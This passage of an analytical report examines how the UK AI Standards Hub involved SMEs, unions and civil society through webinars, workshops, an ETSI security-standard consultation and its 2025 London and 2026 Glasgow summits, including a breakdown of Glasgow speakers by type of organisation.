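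A second webinar, on 29 February 2024, covered the five principles in the government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation, which include fairness and accountability. The AI Standards Hub's *Innovate UK BridgeAI* explains that Turing Institute researchers had identified which standards might help a company follow each principle, and that participants could question them. The Turing Institute then held a series of informal online conversations for BridgeAI from September 2024 to June 2025. Some had little to do with standards, such as the June 2025 session, which, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *AI Insight Chat Series*, was about how creative businesses can protect their work.

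Farming, construction and the creative industries have many small firms, so BridgeAI was a sensible way to reach SMEs. The event notices don't include attendance figures. The programme's purpose was to help businesses use AI, and firms that learned which standards to follow may not have wanted to help write new ones.

### Recruitment and employment

The Hub involved trade unions and civil society much more directly in its work on AI in recruitment and employment. Employers use AI to screen CVs, allocate shifts, set wages and monitor staff. In *New work on the use of AI in recruitment and employment*, Sharadjaya announced a research project on whether standards could help the UK and the EU govern such uses in compatible ways. Workshops would help determine what the project should study.

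The first workshop, on 23 February 2024, was for people from the UK. The second, on 14 March, was online and also included people from the EU. Sharadjaya reports in *Updates from our AI in recruitment and employment workshop series* that more than 40 people took part across the two, from trade unions, advocacy groups, government, universities, consultancies and standards bodies. Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, presented the TUC's draft bill on AI and employment. The Institute for the Future of Work presented its guidance on giving workers a say in the algorithmic systems that employers introduce. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group, sent its director on AI and human rights to the second workshop.

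Participants disagreed about how much standards should do. Some thought they could clarify vague terms in the law and encourage good practice until stronger laws were in place. One anonymous survey respondent worried about "displacing value-laden decisions with technocratic decisions" without involving the people affected. Others argued that standards bodies should not make ethical judgements about hiring and management. Sharadjaya also records a trade union representative's concern that unions had little input into AI standards in the UK. Training or money might bring in unions that want to join standards committees, but would not persuade those that think Parliament should decide the matter.

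The participants affected the research plan. They advised the researchers to consider fairness, privacy, transparency, and dignity and autonomy together, and the researchers concluded that they should also treat digital exclusion as a kind of unfairness. Sharadjaya adds that participants disagreed about whether standards should fill gaps in the law or help employers comply with it, so the researchers left both options open.

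One argument for filling gaps was that recruiters have fewer legal duties towards candidates than employers have towards staff. Sharadjaya mistakenly extends this to the EU by saying that hiring tools fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category, which includes systems for recruiting and selecting people. The argument is therefore stronger for the UK than for the EU.

Unlike the transparency workshop of January 2023, these workshops had no draft to amend. Two speakers at the second workshop were involved in ISO's committee on human resource management, so participants at least met people who write standards in the field. But Sharadjaya's posts on the workshops don't mention any resulting draft, standards proposal or new committee member.

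### The draft standard on securing AI

The Hub returned to drafting with EN 304 223, a European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) standard that sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI systems.

A webinar on 24 September 2024 had already covered how AI security standards could take account of the people whom insecure systems harm. The AI Standards Hub's *Towards secure AI for all* lists three speakers: Issy Hall of DSIT, Chiara Giovannini of the consumer body ANEC, and Kris Shrishak, a public interest technologist at Enforce. Two of the three spoke for consumers or the public interest, which made this one of the Hub's better efforts to give such groups a platform.

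The session on the draft itself followed on 6 November 2025. The AI Standards Hub's *ETSI EN 304 223 (Securing Artificial Intelligence)* advertised it as "an opportunity to shape the draft". Hall introduced the text, and participants responded through questions and live polls on its definitions, practicality and gaps. Places were limited, and the Hub expected everyone to read the documents beforehand.

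The session came late in the process. The requirements began as a DSIT code of practice, and ETSI had published a technical specification based on it earlier in 2025. ETSI was now turning the specification into a European standard, on which national bodies such as BSI consult and vote. In *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, Hall expected this stage to end in December, a few weeks after the session. Participants could still hope for clearer wording, but a different approach to AI security would have meant reopening a text that ETSI had already published.

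ETSI has since adopted the standard. Hall writes that the session helped people to comment on the draft and included "a range of industry participants". The Hub had also invited civil society, but she mentions nobody from it and does not say what participants asked for or whether ETSI changed anything. The feedback might still be useful, since the Hub also wanted it for future versions and guidance. ETSI was planning a further report on generative AI, covering subjects such as deepfakes, disinformation and copyright.

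### London, March 2025

The Hub's first Global Summit took place in London on 17 and 18 March 2025. The Hub organised it with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the UN human rights office and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups.

The first day covered AI standards in general. The head of BSI and senior officials from ISO, IEC and ETSI discussed how their organisations work together, and measurement institutes from four countries described how they test AI. A panel on human rights included ARTICLE 19, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, and Paradigm Initiative, which promotes digital rights in Africa. Another panel, with speakers from Kenya's standards bureau and Brazil's software association, considered why some regions have taken little part in writing standards.

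The second day was about foundation models, large AI models that developers can adapt to many purposes. Speakers from AI safety institutes and standards bodies discussed how the two groups could work together. Later panels covered the environmental impact of these models and the governance of openly available ones.

The AI Standards Hub describes the format as keynotes, panels and "lightning talks", so participants had no text to work on. It published recordings of both days, but its summit page has no report or joint recommendations.

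### Glasgow, March 2026

The second summit, on 16 and 17 March 2026, was at the Scottish Event Campus in Glasgow. The London partners returned, joined by The Data Lab (Scotland's innovation centre for data and AI) and Responsible AI UK (a research programme). The theme was more practical, with sessions on AI assurance (testing, auditing and certifying AI systems), risk management, healthcare and self-driving vehicles. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee JTC 21, spoke about extending standards from the risks of AI to its quality and performance.

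Two sessions started from documents agreed in Seoul. The first panel discussed the Seoul Statement, a commitment to inclusive, human-centred AI standards, which a standards summit adopted in December 2025. The programme's description of a later session on human rights dates the Statement to May 2024, confusing it with the Seoul Declaration, a broader text on safety, innovation and inclusivity in AI that governments agreed that month.

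Attendees took a more active part in the Glasgow summit than in the London one. Responsible AI UK held roundtables to help shape recommendations on evaluating AI in settings such as policing and healthcare. Participants in a workshop on critical infrastructure looked for obstacles to applying the ETSI security standard. NPL and the Partnership on AI asked attendees about assurance, and their workshop has the clearest published outcome.

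Pratt, in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, reports that 46 per cent of 76 respondents chose legislation as a promising way to increase demand for independent assurance. Incident reporting and public registers of AI uses came second, at 41 per cent. Asked at the workshop about the biggest gaps in the field, 52 per cent named low demand. The audience was invited and probably included many people who sell or study assurance. Pratt draws policy lessons from their views but does not mention sending them to a standards committee.

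In *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*, the journalist White reported that Luis Aranda of the OECD said standards describe what good AI looks like but "don't tell you how to measure good". Aranda also called for more inclusive and globally representative governance.

### Watching from elsewhere

In-person attendance at both summits was by invitation. The AI Standards Hub announced before the London summit that anyone could watch the livestream, and it later put recordings of both summits online. People could therefore hear speakers such as the head of BSI without paying for travel or accommodation, and could choose which sessions to watch.

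The Hub's summit pages mention no way for remote viewers to ask questions, vote in polls or join the roundtables. Viewers missed the coffee breaks and receptions, where a newcomer might have met a committee manager, and the summits gave them no particular draft to comment on afterwards.

In January 2026 the AI Standards Hub's forum listed nine threads about the Hub's events, none of them for the London summit. Seven had only one "voice", presumably the person who opened the thread.

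### Who spoke in Glasgow

The AI Standards Hub lists 67 speakers for the Glasgow summit. The table counts each speaker once, under the organisation listed beside their name, regardless of how many sessions they spoke in. The table groups the Turing Institute, BSI, NPL and the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) as the organisations behind the Hub.

| Type of organisation | Speakers | Share |
|---|---|---|
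| Organisations behind the Hub | 17 | 25% |
| Universities | 14 | 21% |
| Companies | 13 | 19% |
| Governments and public agencies | 6 | 9% |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 6 | 9% |
| Other standards bodies | 5 | 7% |
| Non-profits and professional bodies | 4 | 6% |
| Trade associations | 2 | 3% |
| Trade unions | 0 | 0% |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Adam Leon Smith, for example, counts as a non-profit speaker because he chairs the AIQI Consortium, but he is also deputy chair of ART/1. Reclassifying a few people would still leave the Hub's own organisations with about a quarter of the speakers and civil society with very few. The four non-profit speakers came from the AIQI Consortium, SaferAI, the Partnership on AI and the Association of AI Ethicists, none of which is a consumer group or a charity that represents people affected by AI.

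SMEs were better represented. Several of the 13 companies appear to be small, including Leiwand.ai, a start-up whose co-founder, Rania Wazir, had presented the draft transparency standard in 2022. But many of the companies sell AI testing, assurance or advice, so they already know the field and have a commercial reason to take part. Small firms that only use AI were much harder to find.

Civil society had been more visible in London, where 11 of the 62 listed speakers came from think tanks, rights groups and other non-profits. That count excludes speakers from three bodies with close ties to the technology industry (the Frontier Model Forum, MLCommons and the Linux Foundation). London had no trade union speakers either.

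Unions were most noticeably absent from a Glasgow session on how people work with AI, which covered employees' ability to question a system's output. The speakers came from BSI, Dell, the University of Strathclyde and the Confederation of British Industry, which represents employers. The Hub had worked with the TUC on closely related questions two years earlier.

Charities and unions may have been in the audience or at the roundtables, but a speaker list does not record attendance, and the Hub has not published a breakdown of audience members or roundtable participants.

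### Progress on the remedies of 2023

In 2023, the Hub's partners proposed holding events in more cities, helping with travel costs, supporting civil society and funding community projects. Holding the summit in Glasgow moved a major event away from London, but it helped people in Scotland only if they were invited, and the summit notices mention no travel grants.

Civil society received invitations to speak and, in the employment workshops, a real chance to shape a research project. This is some support, but it does not pay for the working days spent on a committee. There is no public sign of the fellowship programme the partners had suggested, or of the funded community projects. BridgeAI was well funded, but its purpose was to get businesses to adopt AI.

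### Are summits worth holding?

The best argument for a summit is that it brings together people who can change how standards bodies work. The leaders of BSI or ISO could offer bursaries or simplify their procedures, and ministers could fund these changes, whereas a webinar cannot make committee work cheaper. In London, these people shared a programme with groups that find it difficult to participate.

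The summits also reached people outside Britain. Jocelle Batapa-Sigue, a Philippine government undersecretary, attended the London summit, and *Driving global AI cooperation* (2025), an article on her website, draws lessons from it for her country. In *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Paul Gaskell of DSIT cites the Hub and the London summit as evidence of Britain's commitment to international cooperation. But foreign officials and heads of standards bodies are not among the people the Hub calls underrepresented.

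The argument against the summits as a form of participation is that the Hub chose who could attend, and attendees mostly discussed standards in general. The 90-minute session on EN 304 223 came late, but it gave participants a better chance of changing a standard than two days of summit panels did. A summit could still do more for participation in the long run if it led a standards body to change its rules or pay for people's time, but neither summit has produced a published commitment of that kind.

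### The Hub in late 2026

It is unclear who leads the Hub. Florian Ostmann, who led the Turing Institute's work on it, has left for the London School of Economics, although he spoke in Glasgow. The Hub has not publicly named a successor. Chris Nathan, a policy fellow, welcomed the Glasgow audience on the Turing Institute's behalf, and Arcangelo Leone De Castris, a research manager there, supports the Hub's development.

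UKAS's position is also slightly ambiguous. The AI Standards Hub still describes itself as a partnership of the Turing Institute, BSI and NPL, and lists UKAS separately among the organisations behind it, but the Glasgow programme called all four organisations partners. In practice, UKAS helped to open and close the summit. Its *AI Standards Hub Global Summit 2026* presents the event as a chance to discuss credible assurance, which is UKAS's main interest.

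There is no public figure for the Hub's current funding. An article by techUK, the technology trade association, calls the Hub government-funded, but it also wrongly places the March 2025 summit in Glasgow, so it is not a careful source. The UK government's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2026), a digital standards strategy published on 17 June, names the Hub as one way to help people overcome barriers to joining SDOs but gives no budget. The strategy also proposes grants, mentoring and monitoring of UK participation, which could all help charities and small firms. However, it prioritises technologies that matter for growth and security and calls for standards to be "industry-led", so charities may not be the first to receive grants.

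The Hub's most recent known event is the Glasgow summit. DSIT held the UK Digital Standards Summit at the same venue that afternoon, which was also by invitation and livestreamed. On 3 June 2026 the Hub's *Events* page listed no upcoming events, and it is unclear whether the Hub has held any since.

Other organisations have started to consult some of the same people. In June 2026 the government launched an AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing (Computer Weekly, *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, 2026). In September NPL's new Centre for AI Measurement asked for evidence on AI testing, with a deadline of 9 October. The answers will help to decide which testing problems the centre tackles first (Crick, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, 2026). For a small organisation, replying to NPL may be a better use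 of time than watching a summit, because NPL has asked a specific question and said what it will do with the answers.
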